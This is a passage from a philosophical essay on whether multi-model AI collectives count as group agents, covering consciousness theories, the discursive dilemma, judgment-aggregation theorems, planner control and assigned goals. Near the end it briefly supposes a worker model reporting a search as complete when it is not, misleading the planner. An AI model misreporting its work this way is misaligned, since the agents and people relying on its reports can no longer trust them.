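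Whether collective agents have experience depends on which functional features accompany experience, and theories of consciousness differ on this. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it has a central workspace that collects information from specialised parts and distributes it to the whole system. On a generous reading, an AI collective's shared memory is such a workspace, so the theory might imply that many ordinary software systems are conscious. List accepts that the theory allows for group consciousness, but worries that it gives conditions for awareness and merely stipulates that experience comes with it.

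He prefers integrated information theory, according to which a system's degree of consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi). In the simplified version he uses, one divides the system's components into two sets, A and B. One fixes the present state of A, lets the state of B vary at random, and measures in bits how uncertain A's next state becomes. This uncertainty, written H(Y_A | X_A), indicates how much A depends on B. One does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. Φ is that sum for the division at which the two sets depend on each other least, after adjusting for their size.

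For example, if two switches each copy the other's last position, Φ is 2, because fixing one and randomising the other leaves one bit of uncertainty in each direction. If each switch instead reverses its own position, Φ is 0, because neither depends on the other.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in firms, courts and states. First, large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units. Second, even a board of directors would keep working in a fairly orderly way if some members behaved at random, because the others would respond sensibly. Third, most of the information processing happens inside individual people rather than in the connections between them. The third reason seems to apply equally to an AI planner and its workers, which exchange short messages after a lot of internal computation. But the theory measures physical systems, so a proper answer would also depend on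 the servers they run on.

List calls his argument tentative, and it rests on a controversial theory rather than on measurement. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a reply to List, argues that groups could, at least in principle, have the kind of integration that consciousness may require. List allows for that in science fiction, and the China brain is a good candidate because its relevant processing runs almost entirely through the radios. His case against group consciousness is stronger for existing groups than for groups in general.

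Some philosophers instead rule out group consciousness with an anti-nesting principle, on which a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. Integrated information theory has a version in which only the level with the highest integration (Φ) is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election could then make the electorate more integrated than any voter, so that one more postal vote would make every voter lose consciousness while behaving as before. Kammerer, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), proposes a narrower principle that excludes only groups whose conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, doubts that this excludes all real groups and finds the principle ad hoc.

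Schwitzgebel reports an objection that David Chalmers suggested without endorsing: the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of its people and only slightly from how they are connected. The objection matters for agency too. Schwitzgebel illustrates it with an anthead run by two intelligent beings who sit in its hump and talk. We would naturally credit whatever the animal does to those two. An AI collective with a planner and three workers is much more like this animal than like an anthead with ten million simple insects, so we have to ask how much of the collective's flexibility comes from its organisation.

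Read literally, the three conditions let in the thermostat and the scripted workflow, so we should also require the whole system to be flexible across varied circumstances. The marionette calls for care about where we draw the system's boundary. The look-up machine already fails the conditions if they concern internal states. The China brain and the United States give us no reason to make agency harder to achieve, because in those cases people mainly resist the idea that a collective feels something. For List, the difference between agency and feeling matters in practice. An oil company can be responsible for a spill without having rights for its own sake, and any rights it does have must be justified by what they do for individuals.

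## Proofs about voting: when a group's judgments can be consistent

A collective with contradictory beliefs has trouble acting on them, because they support incompatible actions. Voting can produce such contradictions even if every voter is consistent.

Suppose the web service slows down shortly after a software update. Three checkers in the collective study the evidence and vote on three propositions: that the update caused the slowdown, that removing it is safe, and that the collective should remove it because both are true. Checker A accepts all three. Checker B also blames the update, but thinks removing it is unsafe because other software now depends on it. Checker C thinks removing it is safe, but blames the slowdown on a full disk.

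| | The update caused the slowdown | Removing it is safe | Both, so remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | yes | yes | yes |
| Checker B | yes | no | no |
| Checker C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A and B blame the update, A and C think removing it is safe, and only A believes both. Each premise therefore has a majority, but the majorities are different pairs of checkers, so most checkers deny that both premises are true. The group contradicts itself even though no checker has made a logical mistake. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in contract cases with several judges, where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

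If each checker decided about each premise by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes (9.4 per cent) would produce this result. Better checkers don't necessarily avoid it. If both premises are true and each checker has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising each of them, the dilemma arises 9.8 per cent of the time. If that chance is 60 per cent, a larger panel makes the dilemma much more likely. Each checker accepts both premises only 36 per cent of the time, so a panel of 101 would accept each premise and reject the conclusion in more than nine cases out of ten. The dilemma never arises if the checkers always agree, as near-identical copies of one model may.

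### What no aggregation rule can do

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns the judgments of the members into one judgment of the group. List and Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. They ask for a rule that meets four requirements:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent. The operator can't assume that the pattern in the table won't occur.
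- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who holds which views. If B and C swapped all their votes, the result would stay the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same checkers accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.
- *Complete and consistent output.* The group accepts each proposition or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

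No rule can meet all four if the group has to judge two independent propositions and whether both are true. The table proves this for three checkers. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. Two checkers accept that the update caused the slowdown, two accept that removing it is safe, and two (B and C) accept that these two claims are not both true. So the group must accept all three judgments or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it contradicts itself again by denying each of the first two claims while holding that both are true.

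List's proof extends this to larger odd-numbered panels by adding checkers in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the claims still have equal numbers of supporters. An even-numbered panel can split equally between "both" and "not both", and the rule must then accept both conclusions or neither. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds of the votes.

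If a panel relaxes anonymity, for instance to give its most reliable checker extra votes, but keeps the other three requirements, the only rule left is a dictatorial one, under which the group's judgment is always that of one fixed member. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved that under those three requirements the group's judgments always match those of one fixed member or are always the exact opposite of them. The second option fails here because the opposite of B's views is inconsistent. It says that the update didn't cause the slowdown, that removing it is safe, and that the update did cause the slowdown and is safe to remove.

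They also replaced systematicity with a weaker requirement, independence, which lets the group use different rules for different propositions but still makes it settle each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone. If the rule must also accept every proposition that all members accept, and the propositions have enough logical connections, the only rules left are again dictatorial.

The checkers' three propositions have too few connections for this second theorem to apply. The checkers could adopt a veto rule, under which the group accepts a proposition in the table if all three checkers accept it and otherwise accepts its negation. The group would then hold that the update is not to blame, that removing it is unsafe, and that it should stay. These views are consistent, but one checker's dissent would be enough for the group to conclude that the update is not to blame, which is a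 poor way to treat evidence. The veto rule also fails if the checkers have to rank three or more possible repairs. Rankings have enough connections for the second theorem to apply, and Dietrich and List used it to derive Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining people's preferences.

The difficulty arises with numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no questions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates instead also gives inconsistent figures.

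The new theorem covers problems in which three or more variables constrain one another. It shows that no rule for combining members' estimates can meet six conditions at once: accept every consistent set of estimates, treat the members alike, be neutral between two rival sets of estimates, settle each variable separately, keep its answer when another member comes to agree with it, and always produce consistent estimates.

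### Ways out and what they cost

Since many groups do hold reasonably consistent views, they must be giving up at least one of the requirements.

The most popular way is to vote on the premises first and derive the conclusion from them. The checkers would then remove the update. This procedure breaks systematicity, because votes on the conclusion no longer count, and it overrules the two checkers who oppose removal. Someone also has to decide which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this, since some may treat as a premise what others treat as a conclusion. For example, an engineer who is surer that the update should stay than of anything about its effects could reasonably start from that judgment and draw conclusions about the effects.

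Voting on premises also gives members a reason to misreport. Moen's pump committee had the same pattern of votes as the checkers, and Ben got his way by denying a premise he believed. Dietrich and List proved in 2026 that a voting rule can prevent profitable misreporting for every combination of views only if it settles each question by the votes on that question alone, which premises-first voting does not do.

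If the checkers instead vote only on the conclusion, they keep the update, and Ben's trick would be pointless. But the group then has no view on whether the update caused the slowdown. It can't give the operator a reason for its decision, and it has no earlier judgment to use when another update from the same supplier arrives next week. If the operator asks for a vote on the premises as well, the contradiction comes back.

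In a third procedure, the group votes on questions in a fixed order and skips any that earlier answers have settled. This suits groups whose questions arise over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises may leave it little choice.

But the order of the questions can determine the result. If the checkers vote on the premises first, they remove the update. If they start with the conclusion, they decide to keep it, and then they agree that it caused the slowdown. Together, these two judgments imply that removing the update is unsafe, so the group adopts this view without a vote, although two of the three checkers disagree.

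Pettit has another objection, which *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) quotes from a 2007 article. When a person notices that their beliefs imply something implausible, it may be rational to drop one of those beliefs. A group that follows a fixed order can't do this, because its earlier judgments always override later ones.

Pettit therefore favours a straw vote, in which the members vote provisionally on each question and look at the results together. If the results conflict, they consider every way of restoring consistency and vote on which to adopt. Each member can see and revise the group's earlier judgments, and Pettit counts this as group reasoning.

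The checkers could restore consistency by accepting removal, by deciding that removal is unsafe, or by deciding that the update was not to blame. These are the positions of A, B and C, so if each checker votes for their own position, the result is a three-way tie. The group can then settle the matter only if it has a tie-breaker or if one of them votes for a position they don't hold. A straw vote also takes time, and someone must first notice the conflict.

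List and Pettit mention two other ways to avoid inconsistency. One is to require more than a bare majority. With three questions, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees that the views the group accepts are consistent, but three checkers would then have to be unanimous. In the table, they don't all agree on any question, so the group would have no opinion while the service stayed slow.

Alternatively, the members can talk until their views have a simpler structure. Majority voting by an odd number of members gives consistent judgments if they can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. The checkers can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the propositions and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might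 change that, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Views that no member holds

With more premises, the group can adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make this sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise gets two of the three votes, so if the group votes on the premises and draws its conclusion from the results, it gives up the pay rise.

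Someone who tried to predict the company's decision by asking each worker "Should you give up the pay rise?" would get it wrong. This supports Pettit's claim that a group's attitude can be more than a summary of its members' attitudes to the same question. But the group's attitude still depends on its members, since anyone who knows the procedure and their votes on the premises can work out the result.

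Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, poses a dilemma for List and Pettit: either group attitudes are not a function of individual attitudes, or, under the conditions where they are, an aggregation rule's output is not an attitude the group holds as an agent. A functionalist has to take the second possibility seriously, because a rule's output is at first only a line of text. If the checkers' verdict goes into a file that no component reads, the collective doesn't believe it. The verdict starts to function as a belief if the third worker removes the update because of it, the planner expects the response time to fall, and the collective reconsiders the verdict when the time doesn't fall. The theorems restrict which sets of judgments a procedure can produce, but even a good procedure isn't enough to give a collective beliefs.

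### "Made, not born"

Pettit concludes that group agents are "made, not born", as Townsend reports. A group has no nervous system to keep its beliefs consistent, so its members have to do this themselves, by adopting a procedure and accepting its results even when they disagree. Pettit calls this collectivising reason.

Townsend asks who can do this. If the group decides to reason as one, it seems to be an agent already and doesn't need to be made into one. If separate individuals decide, it isn't obvious why a conflict between their majorities should concern them. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to replace one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Two want the diving, two want to keep the first programme, and two want to keep the second. This may be a problem for the station, but it isn't one for the viewers, because they don't have to act together.

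Pettit can answer this part of the puzzle. The judges in a court, unlike the viewers, each intend that they should decide cases together, so each has a reason to prevent contradictory rulings even without a group mind. Townsend objects mainly to the next step, from these individual intentions to a group agent. Individuals could jointly adopt a fixed order of questions, but Pettit thinks this is too rigid to make a group properly rational. The straw vote is flexible enough, but Pettit regards reasoning as something an agent does to control its own thinking. The agent that reasons in a straw vote must therefore already be the group, which the straw vote was supposed to turn into an agent. Townsend also doubts that people can jointly intend to become parts of a larger agent. He tentatively suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because other people recognise it as one.

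This objection seems too strong. The founders of a club can agree to carry out its future decisions even when they voted against them. They make that agreement as individuals, and the club can gradually become an agent as they keep to it. Many AI collectives are even less puzzling, because an engineer writes the procedure before the collective exists. An engineer also built List and Pettit's robot, and that didn't stop it from counting as an agent. Townsend's question becomes more interesting if several models work out their own way of resolving disagreements.

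### Which AI collectives the theorem binds

The 2002 theorem applies to any AI collective that settles connected questions by separate votes and treats all voters alike and all questions alike. Its only assumption about the voters is that each one's own views are complete and consistent. If a language model's answers contradict one another, the voting rule starts from even worse inputs.

A single vote on a single question cannot produce inconsistent judgments. One common method, self-consistency, has a model work through the same problem several times and adopts the answer it reaches most often. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits the method to Wang and colleagues. The runs in effect vote only on the conclusion, so two runs that reach the same answer from incompatible premises count as agreeing.

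The theorem doesn't bind a collective in which one component writes the verdict. Suppose the checkers send their reports to the planner, which enters a single decision in the shared memory. The planner can give more weight to B because B inspected the other software, which breaks anonymity. It can also consider all the answers together and notice that they conflict, which breaks systematicity. It is therefore possible for its verdicts to be consistent, though nothing guarantees it. The planner might blame the update on Monday and clear it on Thursday without any new evidence. (If it always enters its own opinion, whatever the checkers report, the rule is dictatorial, and one may doubt that a group agent is left at all.)

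Including a planner in the design isn't enough, however. If the software writes the three majority results straight into the shared memory, one worker may read the two premises and prepare to remove the update, while another reads the third entry and tells the operator that the update is staying. How much inconsistency a collective can have and still be an agent is a separate question, but here the operator would at least get a false report.

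### Language models as voters

Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one use for their 2026 analysis, and List repeats the point in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026). No published experiment seems to have measured how often the discursive dilemma arises among language models. Recent studies mostly test whether a panel of models is right or measure how varied its members' views are. Their results are still relevant because the dilemma can arise only if the voters disagree.

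The usual reason for polling several voters comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The 2026 paper extends this to any number of connected questions. Contradictions then also disappear, because true answers are consistent with each other. But each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong on every question, including the conclusion. In the panel of 101 checkers, each is right 60 per cent of the time about each premise but only 36 per cent of the time about the conclusion, so the result doesn't apply.

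Models also don't err independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

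*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If N voters have an average correlation of ρ (rho) between their votes, they are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two, the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of models that evaluate text.

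Correlation makes the dilemma rarer, but only because the voters share their mistakes. Fifteen models with the same misconception can be consistent as a group and still be wrong. Copies of one model can also disagree if they see different evidence. For example, B and C could be identical models, but one has read the list of software that depends on the update and the other has read the disk report. Dividing up the work makes an AI collective useful, but it can also bring the dilemma back by giving the members different evidence.

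Letting the models talk first, as List and Pettit's last way out suggests, can improve the group's judgments. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged better as a group after discussion than with aggregation alone. They were better at estimating a physical quantity, matching an expert human verdict, detecting hidden malicious behaviour and forecasting. The improvement depended on the models coming from different families.

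Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a different result for value-laden problems with no objectively correct answer. Groups of models had about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human citizens' assemblies, and discussion moved the models' views further apart, while it brought the people's views closer together. Finding the cause of a slowdown is more like a problem with a correct answer, so the checkers may well benefit from discussion. But better answers to separate questions don't show that the answers to connected questions are consistent with each other.

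Other researchers change the voting rule. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) object to simple majority voting on panels of models that grade answers, and have the models debate instead. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) object that a standard majority vote treats all answers equally.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that combines several models' scores for a moral dilemma into one collective score, taking account of each model's reliability, and then adjusts the models that consistently disagree with the result. The operator of an AI collective can thus alter a dissenting model until it agrees, where a company might persuade or outvote a dissenting director. This secures consistency by restricting which views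 the members may hold, and the collective loses the right answer if the dissenter was the only model that had it.

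## Arguments about one member in control: a group agent, or one agent with tools?

A group can always avoid contradicting itself by adopting one consistent member's views on everything. If the collective of three checkers always sides with Checker B, it blames the update for the slowdown, considers removal unsafe and leaves the update in place. Its views would be just as consistent whatever A and C thought. *Group Agency*, a review of List and Pettit's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that a rule can satisfy any three of the four requirements in their theorem, and that a dictatorial rule satisfies all but anonymity.

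The collective can also meet all three conditions for agency, because B's verdicts represent the world, the 200-millisecond target is the collective's motivation, and a worker acts on both.

There is clearly an agent here, unlike in the thermostat case, but it may just be B. A shop owner with four obedient employees is an agent, and perhaps the shop is too, but we would like a theory of group agency to explain what the shop adds to the owner.

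List and Pettit can mark the difference by whether a group has autonomy from its members. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account, a group like the worker-owners, who gave up a pay rise that each of them wanted to keep, has some autonomy. A group under a dictator has none, because anyone can find out the group's view on any proposition by asking the dictator. But autonomy isn't one of the three conditions, so a group could lack it and still be an agent by the definition.

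### Hobbes's spokesperson

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought one person's words could unify a group. On his authorisation theory, as Townsend explains, a group agent forms when people authorise a privileged part of the group to speak and act for the whole. List and Pettit call this "redundant realism", because everything it lets us say about the group is "already expressible in individual-level language". If a merchant company's spokesman wants to trade with Lisbon and the other merchants go along with him, saying that the company wants to trade with Lisbon adds nothing. List and Pettit also reject the opposite tradition, in which some force beyond the members animates the group, because they find it mysterious.

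Pettit gives Hobbes more credit in his 2023 article. In the procedure he takes from Hobbes, the members first establish a single spokesperson and let this person decide what the group should aim at and take as true, and revise those decisions when appropriate. The members then receive the tasks that will let the group pursue those aims. What the spokesperson says about the group becomes true because the members intend to behave as the spokesperson's words require. If the spokesperson says that the company wants to trade with Lisbon, then it does, whereas a clerk who says so is only reporting and may be mistaken. The spokesperson loses this power over members who leave or revolt.

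Pettit doesn't find the dictator model interesting in itself, since few bodies work this way. He adds that we might describe such a body as an individual with enlarged powers, who gets other people to pursue his desires according to his representations, though he doesn't say we must. He takes from Hobbes the idea of a voice that members can follow, which need not belong to any one person.

Pettit then distinguishes ready-made voices from constructed ones. A dictator's voice is ready-made because his own will settles what he says. A majority's voice is also ready-made because it follows mechanically from the votes. Members who use the straw vote construct a voice, because their first votes don't determine how they will resolve a conflict. The group therefore has to make up its mind, and Pettit concludes that it has a mind of its own.

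This distinction works less well for an AI planner. A planner that reads conflicting reports and decides which to reject also builds a view from material others supplied, but it does so alone. Pettit allows a group to hand such conflicts to a committee that may "even dictate the change to make". If the committee had only one member, that member would be a dictator whenever the majorities conflicted.

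Pettit's distinction between hands-on and arm's-length control also makes Hobbes's model less redundant than it looks. A spokesperson with hands-on control takes part directly in applying the rules, while one with arm's-length control lets standard routines run and steps in only when problems arise. Suppose the merchants' spokesman laid down rules for rerouting ships years ago and is now asleep. A clerk hears that a storm has closed a harbour and, following the rules, sends a ship elsewhere. The company has acted on a belief about the storm that its spokesman doesn't have, so we can't translate it into one of his beliefs, though we could still try to translate it into beliefs of the clerk and the captain.

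So whether one member has the final say matters less than how much of what the group believes and does must pass through that member's mind.

### Dictators, offices and bound spokespersons

"The planner is in control" can describe at least three arrangements, and a diagram of the components might look the same for all of them.

The planner may be a dictator, whose judgment prevails whatever anyone else thinks. Such a planner decides that a full disk caused the slowdown before any worker has looked, and has the third worker clear the disk regardless of what the second finds in the logs. The workers are still useful for carrying out tasks, but nothing they learn affects what the collective believes.

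The planner may instead have the role of deciding while depending on other components' reports. If it can't inspect the servers, it knows the response time only because the first worker measured it. This resembles a distributed premise-based procedure, which is premises-first voting in which different members settle different premises. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists this procedure among the methods List and Pettit accept. If the first worker's figure simply counts as the response time, and the second worker's finding counts as the cause, the planner decides what to do about a situation the workers have described.

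Or the planner may be a spokesperson who is bound by what the group has already said. The straw vote binds a group's voice in this way, since the members check each new vote against their earlier ones. Suppose the shared memory contains a promise to the operator that the collective won't restart the database during working hours. A bound planner can't order a restart at noon, even if it is convinced that a restart would help. For the promise to bind the planner, though, something else has to enforce it, such as software that rejects the order or a worker that checks the record and declines. A planner that can delete the promise and then order the restart is a dictator that keeps a diary. (What a spokesperson's promises do for the group's answerability to outsiders is a further matter.)

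The formal definition of a dictatorial rule doesn't distinguish dictators from offices, because it compares the members' judgments with the group's and ignores how the members reached theirs. Suppose the planner suspects a full disk, then reads the second worker's report about a slow query, changes its mind and records the query as the cause. Across a hundred such records, the planner's final opinion always matches the record, so it looks like a dictator, but the opinion it held before the workers reported often doesn't match. To tell which kind of control it has, we need to change the reports and see whether its verdict changes.

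### Three ways to describe the same system

The simplest description is that the planner is one agent using tools, and that simplicity is the best argument for it. The planner already has beliefs, a target and the means to act, so positing a second agent with the same beliefs and target would explain nothing more. This holds even though the workers are clever. A shepherd's dog is itself an agent, but when the shepherd decides to sell the flock, we don't attribute the decision to the shepherd and the dog together.

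Someone who thinks the collective is a group agent with a central office can reply that decisions often belong to a post rather than to the person who holds it. When a finance director approves a budget, the company is committed to it even if she privately thinks it unwise and resigns the next day. Similarly, the planner's verdict becomes the collective's verdict because of where the software sends it. If the software sent the second worker's verdict to the same place instead, the other components would act on that one.

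A third description is of agents nested in a larger agent, where the planner wants its plan to work, a worker wants to finish its search, and the whole wants a fast service. Functionalism supports this description, because a system that meets the conditions for agency doesn't stop meeting them when it becomes part of something bigger. Pettit already treats ants and bees as agents that make up a larger agent.

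The nested description is compatible with the central-office one, which says that the whole is an agent and leaves open whether the planner is one too. Both can be criticised as redundant unless the attitudes of the whole sometimes differ from the planner's. For example, a worker might remove the index because it was filling the disk, and record this in the shared memory. Until the planner next reads the memory, it believes that the index is in place, while the other workers measure, search and repair on the assumption that it's gone. For those few minutes, we would predict the collective's behaviour badly if we relied on the planner's beliefs.

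### Four tests on the web service

We can try to decide between these descriptions by interfering with the system. Suppose the response time has again risen to 350 milliseconds because of a slow query. The planner chose to add an index rather than store the query's results for reuse, though both repairs were equally promising, and the third worker is halfway through adding the index.

First, the operator replaces the planner with a model from another developer and sees whether the goals and plans persist. The new planner can read the 200-millisecond goal in the operator's instruction, but the operator never chose the index, so whether that plan persists is more informative. If the new planner stops work on the index and starts storing results, the plan was the old planner's. If it finishes the index, the plan has survived the replacement.

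A sceptic could say that the new planner merely read its predecessor's notes and agreed with them. The operator can check this by leaving the post empty for ten minutes before filling it. If the workers finish the index, measure the response time and remove the index when it doesn't help, then the old planner controlled them only indirectly, and the collective revised its beliefs and acted on them without any planner. If everything stops, the test shows only that the post is necessary, as many posts in human organisations are.

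In the second test, the operator stops the workers from reporting and checks whether the collective relies less on its beliefs as they age. If the last measurement was 180 milliseconds and the planner still treats it as current six hours later, the figure was no longer functioning as a belief. A better planner would mark it as out of date and stop relying on it.

Decay alone doesn't make the workers members. A cook whose thermometer breaks also loses her beliefs about the oven's temperature, and the thermometer was only a tool. So the operator should try replacing each worker with a simple script. A script could easily replace the first worker, which only measures, but probably not the second, which has to judge from a pattern in the logs whether the problem is the query or the disk. If the planner never sees the logs and can't check that judgment, an important part of forming the collective's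 belief happens outside the planner. The collective could still be one agent with tools, since people rely on expert advisers without forming a group agent with them, but we can't explain the belief by examining the planner alone.

Third, the operator lets a worker's report contradict the plan. After the index is finished, the second worker reports that the query is now fast but the service is still slow because a disk is full. A planner that depends on reports would ask for a new measurement and then change the plan, while a dictator would order another index. The operator should also try a false report, because a planner that changes the plan whenever a report contradicts it isn't responding to evidence either.

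If the planner weighs the report and changes its mind, this fits a single well-informed agent as well as it fits a group. It is more revealing if the planner doesn't change its mind. Suppose the software blocks any change to the servers while an unresolved report contradicts the reason for it. The planner is still convinced that a second index will help, but the collective doesn't add one. The collective's behavior now depends on a conflict between its components' findings, not just on the planner's opinion.

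The last test is to erase the shared memory and keep the planner. If the planner's working context already contains every instruction, report and decision, it can carry on as before, and the memory was only a backup. If the planner retries repairs that failed last week, the collective's knowledge of those failures was in the memory. This result doesn't rule out one agent with tools either, since a forgetful person who loses a diary also repeats mistakes. But if the planner then asks the workers what they have done, and they reconstruct the list of changes from the logs and their own contexts, the collective's beliefs were spread across its parts and it could repair them, much as a company can recover from a fire in its archive.

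The argument from economy is strongest if the plans change when the planner is replaced, scripts can replace the workers, contradictory reports count only when the planner accepts them, and the planner doesn't need the memory. The opposite results would make it hard to identify the planner with the agent. Many systems will give mixed results. For example, if the plans stay the same under a new planner but scripts can do all the workers' jobs, the best candidate for the agent is the planner's post together with the memory, and the workers are its tools. Whether this is a *group* agent depends on whether it has more than one member.

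### When every member is a copy of the same model

An AI collective can also consist entirely of copies of one model. The planner and the three workers then differ only in their contexts, which contain their instructions and whatever they have read and written so far. This has no close human parallel, because a person can't search the logs in one room while planning the repair in another. Even twins have had different lives, and committee members with similar educations still remember different things from before they joined.

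One might conclude that the four copies are a single member that the engineer has put to work four times, since any copy would probably infer the same thing from a piece of evidence. It is also hard to say which copy is in control. If all four read the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, each copy's verdict would always match the collective's, so each would be a dictator by the formal definition. Majority voting would give the same results as letting any one copy decide.

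But the copies don't usually read the same evidence. The second worker has seen in the logs that the disk is full, while the planner still believes that the query is to blame. For a functionalist, these are two beliefs in two places, because the worker's discovery can't affect what the planner does until a message reaches the planner. The copies share something more like a character and education than a mind.

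To count members, then, it makes more sense to count contexts, together with the jobs attached to them, than copies of the model. If the operator swapped the contexts of the copy that has been planning and the copy that has been searching the logs, the work would go on as before. A server can even process all four contexts with a single stored copy. Counting stored copies would then give one member, although the arrangement of beliefs and reports is the same as with four.

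Separate contexts matter because each can hold information that the others lack. Suppose an engineer has a model write the planner's part and the workers' parts in turn within one context. Each part can then draw on everything written so far, so the reports between them add no information, and the system is better described as one agent that labels parts of its reasoning with different roles. At the other extreme, four instances of the model, each with its own context, can hold contradictory beliefs for hours if they exchange only short messages.

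One person can plan a car trip for Tuesday while believing that the car will be at the garage that day, without connecting the two, so contradiction alone doesn't show that there are several agents. But a person who notices such a conflict has to resolve it, whereas two people can agree to differ. Each copy has to keep its own context consistent to do its job, and the planner and the second worker must also settle whether the query or the disk is to blame, because they are repairing the same service. These demands for consistency, within each context and across the whole, fit the nested description.

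The copies may still be members in a weaker sense than people are. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews bases his own theory of groups on the difference between acting as a group member and acting as a private person. He distinguishes two questions a member can ask: "What should I do, given what I expect of the others?" and "What should we do as a group?" Human members can get different answers because they have lives and interests outside the group, and List and Pettit devote a chapter to organising groups so that members who pursue their own advantage don't undermine them. A worker whose context begins with its assignment and ends with its report has no outside life. It could still put its own part first, for instance by reporting a search as complete just to be done with it. The two questions then have different answers for the worker too, even though the planner it misleads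 is a copy of the same model.

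## Arguments about assigned objectives: whose goals are they?

No part of the web service chose the 200-millisecond target, however we divide the service into agents and tools. The operator set it and could change it tomorrow. One might conclude that the target is the operator's goal and that the collective only serves it, as a clock serves someone who wants to be on time.

The robot in List and Pettit's book got its goal from its builder, who wanted bottles to stand upright and made a machine to keep them that way. Pettit says that agents typically pursue their goals because selection or a designer made them do so. He adds that a designer can instead give an agent a procedure for working out which goals to pursue, and that an agent's purposes may be fixed or flexible.

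### What makes an assigned goal a goal

On Pettit's account, a condition is a system's goal if the system takes corrective action when the condition doesn't hold. A clock that runs ten minutes slow does nothing to correct itself, so showing the right time is a purpose that other people have for the clock. A robot that goes to a fallen bottle to set it upright is taking corrective action, so keeping the bottle upright is the robot's own goal.

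On this account, having a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. Suppose a fault in a factory joined some spare parts into a second robot, identical to the first. Nobody would have meant it to do anything, but it would set bottles upright just as reliably, so it would have the same goal.

The operator and the collective can also have the same goal, so showing that it is the operator's doesn't show that it isn't the collective's. If the operator leaves the company and everyone there forgets about the service, the collective may go on clearing disks. No human would then want the service to be fast, but we would still need that goal to predict what the collective will do.

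List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of possible states or assignments of utility to them. Again, it makes no difference who set the target. He also argues that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped one's preferences. A judge who holds someone responsible for breaking a contract doesn't first ask whether they controlled the formation of their own character. Since List makes intentional agency one of the conditions of free will, agency can't require such control either. (Whether a collective needs some control over its values in order to answer for its conduct is a separate question.)

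*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) rejects the robot example. It grants that a functionalist account explains the robot's movements, but denies that the robot is an agent in the full sense, because we can ascribe beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically. If that is right, the only literal desire is the builder's. List and Pettit would readily agree that the robot lacks much of what human agents have. But a critic who calls its goal metaphorical has to say what a real goal needs besides the right functional role, and philosophers have proposed several answers.

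### Ends that are up to the agent

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher van Lier proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explain in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) that it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. People have decided both that a Mars rover will explore and how it will do so.

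Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that an agent's first goals come from its designer or, metaphorically, from nature, but they require the agent to develop further goals through its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then start trying to crack objects that it has never seen another monkey open.

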